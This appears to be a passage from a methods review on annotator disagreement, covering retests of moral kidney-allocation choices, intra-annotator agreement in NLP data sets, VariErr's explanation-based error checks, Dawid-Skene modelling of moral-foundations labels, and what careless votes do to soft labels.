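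*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) does more to separate carelessness from ambivalence. Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The main experiment had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs, three easy choices and three hard ones, came up twice per session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

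In one of the hard pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The first patient received 52.9% of all the choices and the second 47.1%. On average, participants chose the patient they picked more often 86.4% of the time.

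That figure doesn't measure retest agreement, because someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would still score about 59% on it. Its average and spread suggest that a participant's answers on two random occasions would match about 80% of the time. That would mean somewhat more than half of the variance on this pair is between people, and the same is true of the other two hard pairs.

On the easy pairs, the same people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. Careless clicking would have affected those pairs too, so it can explain only a small part of the 12% to 14% instability on the hard pairs. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on the pair above), which suggests they were more likely hesitating than rushing.

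Boerstler and colleagues then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact about the patients. Participants changed their answers most often when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. This finding is slightly circular, because the estimates also used the repeated answers, but the response times are consistent with it. The researchers add that a participant in this position may be indifferent between the patients, in which case they can choose differently on different days without changing their values.

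In another of their results, much of people's apparent inconsistency comes from fitting models to little data. Models trained on separate sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. But the single-session models learned from at most 60 answers each, while the models of different people used all of a person's sessions. Even for a simulated participant who always followed one fixed rule, agreement between sessions was only 88.6%.

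### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Researchers who build language data sets rarely ask an annotator the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, mostly on machine translation. They then had 16 crowd workers label texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, 50 for each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later.

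In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, a study of hate speech, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) showed 22 bilingual annotators 96 posts for a second time after two to eight weeks. Half of the posts had been switched between English and German, which did not make the annotators less consistent.

The table compares both studies with the averages for the three hard kidney choices. The last column applies the formula above to the two columns before it.

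| Judgment | People | Same answer again | Two people agree | Share of variance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get the kidney? | 52 | About 80% | 54% | About 55% |
| Is this hate speech? | 22 | 74.5% | 64.2% | 29% |
| Is this offensive? | 16 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 19% |
| Is this positive, negative or objective? | 16 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 16 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 34% |
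| Does this phrase refer to something? | 16 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 18% |

People repeated their moral choices about as often as their answers on the most consistent language task, but they disagreed with one another much more on the moral choices, so a larger share of that disagreement was stable. The dilemma results support this, since even the yes-or-no estimate of 0.46 is higher than the estimate for any language task in the table. If moral disagreement is more stable, models can learn more about individuals from their moral judgments than from their labels for hate speech or irony.

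The comparison has weaknesses. The kidney questions listed a few facts in a fixed format, so participants could settle on a rule such as always choosing the patient with more years to gain. Annotators could not apply such a rule to the texts in the language tasks. Some of the kidney questions were also repeated within minutes. The studies used different people, and none retested the same people on both moral and non-moral questions.

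Stable disagreement isn't limited to questions of values, either. Among the language tasks, its share was largest when annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had expected annotators to be more consistent on offensiveness and sentiment, because those tasks depend on personal views, but they were no more consistent there than on the two more technical tasks.

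The hate speech figures also limit how accurately a model could predict each annotator's labels. If annotators repeat their own labels 74.5% of the time, a perfect model of each would predict 74.5% of their labels if the inconsistency is concentrated on a few texts, and up to 85% if it is spread evenly. The LeWiDi winner's error rate of 28.9% on individual irony labels seems less poor given that limit, although the irony annotators may be more or less consistent than the hate speech annotators. Majority votes were more consistent than individual labels, with 88.4% the same in both rounds.

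Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues hoped to sort individual texts by having annotators label them again. If annotators disagree with each other but stick to their own earlier labels, the text should be subjective. If they also change their own labels, the text should be ambiguous or the labels poor. By this scheme, 14.5% of the texts were subjective and 36.5% were ambiguous.

But when two trained researchers classified the texts by hand, their categories didn't match the measurements. Their agreement with each other was also low (kappa 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task). With 16 people per text, the standard error on a text's self-agreement is about 11 percentage points, so a retest of this size is precise enough to describe a whole data set but not a single text.

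### Asking annotators to check their own reasons

A retest shows that an annotator changed an answer, but not whether either answer was a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to identify mistakes by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

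The researchers count a label on an item as an error if every annotator who gave it later rejects their own explanation for it. In one item, the first sentence says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator decided that the second sentence followed from the first, and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." In the second round, all four annotators rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it, so the label was presumably the result of a misreading.

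| Labels kept | Explanations | Different labels, all items | Labels per item | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those their authors still accept | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those most of the other annotators accept | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The annotators judged 129 of their own 878 labels (15%) to be errors. There were 500 items, so the original annotations had 378 labels beyond one per item, and removing the errors left 249. Errors therefore accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

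The estimate depends on who checks the explanations. In the newspaper item, another annotator had called the sentences contradictory because the first says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. If the other annotators' judgments counted instead of each annotator's own, nearly two thirds of the extra labels would be removed.

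The method assumes that people's second judgments are better than their first. That is reasonable when someone has misread a price. On a moral question, someone who sees four explanations and drops their own may have noticed a mistake, given in to the others or wavered, as people did over the kidneys. Letting the other annotators decide which explanations make sense would be riskier, because a person who thinks an owner may always say no could reject every explanation that appeals to family duty. The check would then become another vote on the values in dispute. The instructions would have to make clear that an explanation can make sense even if the reader disagrees with it.

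The 2025 LeWiDi competition took its natural language inference data from VariErr. Leonardelli and colleagues explain that it used only the first round of annotation, so its target distributions include labels that the same annotators later withdrew. A system could improve its score by predicting those mistakes.

### Assuming one true label

Dawid and Skene's method, which infers a hidden true label for each item and an error rate for each annotator, needs neither a retest nor explanations. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) applies a version of it to about 250,000 moral-foundations annotations, from MFTC, the Reddit corpus MFRC and a set of news extracts. For each foundation, the probability that text $i$ has the true label $k$ is

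$$P(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is, and $\theta_{jk,y}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $y$ when the true label is $k$. The starting assumption is that annotators are right more often than wrong, about 80% of the time with two options. Fitting the model to the data then adjusts this rate for each annotator.

Under this model, human annotators missed 52.7% of the moral content on average and saw it where there was none 10.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick missed 19.4% and had a false alarm rate of 16.1%. The paper concludes that people systematically under-detect moral content.

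An example shows how much of this comes from assuming that each tweet has one true label. On tweets about care, the average human miss rate was 50.3% and the false-alarm rate 6.9%. Suppose ten annotators with these error rates read a tweet, four mark it for care, and a fifth of all tweets truly express care. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the tweet expresses care by 7.2, and each "no" multiplies them by 0.54. The model therefore assigns a 94% probability that the tweet expresses care, in which case six of the ten annotators missed it. A soft label would be 0.4, and a majority vote would be "absent".

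If the six annotators had overlooked something, 94% would be the better answer. But they may have had a stricter idea of what counts as an appeal to care, in which case the model has counted a difference in standards as error. In one of the paper's examples, no annotator saw moral language in a post asking whether Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. A specialist who reviewed a selection of such cases agreed with the language models' labels in most of them. But this was one person, and the selection covered only posts where the models had marked much more moral content than people had.

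The news extracts have 73,001 human annotations for 54,867 texts, so most texts had only one human annotator. The analysis adds each language model as an extra annotator, and the model is the only annotator that labelled every text. Much of the apparent human error on this corpus may therefore be disagreement with the language model.

Dawid and Skene's approach is right when the question has a true answer, annotators err independently, and each has a fairly steady error rate. Trained coders who apply a codebook may come close to meeting these conditions. Even so, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), who introduced MFRC in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, say it is often hard to determine whether a comment expresses moral sentiment at all.

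The assumption fails badly for verdicts on conduct. If six annotators always side with family and four always side with owners, they will disagree on every story, yet each annotator would give the same verdicts on a retest. Dawid and Skene's method would treat the six as correct and the four as always mistaken, so it would count each "not wrong" vote from the four as further evidence for "wrong". VariErr's check would keep both camps' labels, provided the annotators stood by their explanations.

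### What careless votes do to a soft label

A soft label copies carelessness as faithfully as conviction. Suppose a share $c$ of annotators click at random between two labels. If $p$ is the share of "wrong" among the attentive ones, the recorded share is on average

$$(1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{2}$$

This is the formula for label smoothing, with the share of careless annotators in place of $\varepsilon$. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, the robbery that everyone condemns gets a soft label of 0.95 instead of 1, while the car story moves only from 0.60 to 0.59. Random clicking therefore distorts the labels of clear-cut stories most, making them look mildly controversial. A researcher can estimate $c$ by including some questions with obvious answers, then reverse the formula.

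An annotator who takes a shortcut, such as looking for a keyword, gives the same wrong answer every time, so neither a soft label nor a retest can distinguish the habit from a sincere view.

Votes from people who are torn are not errors, and a model that predicts how a new panel will vote should be trained on them, since the new panel will include torn people too. These votes matter more when someone reads a 50–50 prediction as evidence of two opposed camps, because torn people can produce the same split.

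Asking the same people again is the most direct way to find out why votes split, but it improves the soft label less than asking new people. In the mixed public described above, ten people who answer once give the vote share with a standard error of 16 percentage points. Asking the same ten again lowers it to 14, while asking ten new people lowers it to 11. It makes more sense to repeat only a sample of the questions. About 300 repeated answers would give a data set's overall self-agreement to within five percentage points, if the answers are independent of each other.

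The researcher also has to wait long enough for participants to forget their answers, and some will drop out in the meantime. Only 16 of the 30 crowd workers who started the four language tasks finished both rounds.

Retests might also expose annotators who use a chatbot to do the work. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared repeated readings of three Sumerian myths by one human expert and three families of language models. Weeks or months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but gave many of the passages different labels, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29. The models' labels were much more stable, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85, so unusually stable labels could suggest that an annotator used a chatbot. But the models repeated the task almost immediately, and one expert's results can't establish how consistently people usually label.

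Confidence ratings take much less effort to collect, since they add only a click. MFRC's annotators rated themselves as not, somewhat or very confident. But they gave only one rating per comment, so the ratings don't show which of the corpus's eight moral categories they were unsure about.

Annotators may also be less firm than they appear when they answer. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people could choose several labels, but 83% of responses had only one. The paper infers that much of the variation lies between individuals and not in each person's uncertainty. Similarly, Boerstler and colleagues let participants reconsider each choice before confirming it, and participants went back less than 2% of the time, even on the hard pairs. Yet the crowd workers in *Consistency is Key*, who labeled natural language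 inference items, changed 27% of their answers within two weeks.

Validation rounds provide the most information but take the most time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the labels and explanations and another 15 on checking them. Together, the four annotators spent about 164 hours on 500 items, or about 20 minutes per item. At that rate, the 32,766 anecdotes in *Scruples* would take nearly 11,000 hours, and they are much longer than the sentence pairs in VariErr.

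Training annotators can prevent some mistakes, but it may also remove disagreement that researchers want to keep. MFRC's 27 original annotators trained for two months. Trager and colleagues warned them not to ignore their own beliefs for the sake of agreement, but then used agreement with the other annotators as one criterion for choosing the five who would label most of the corpus.
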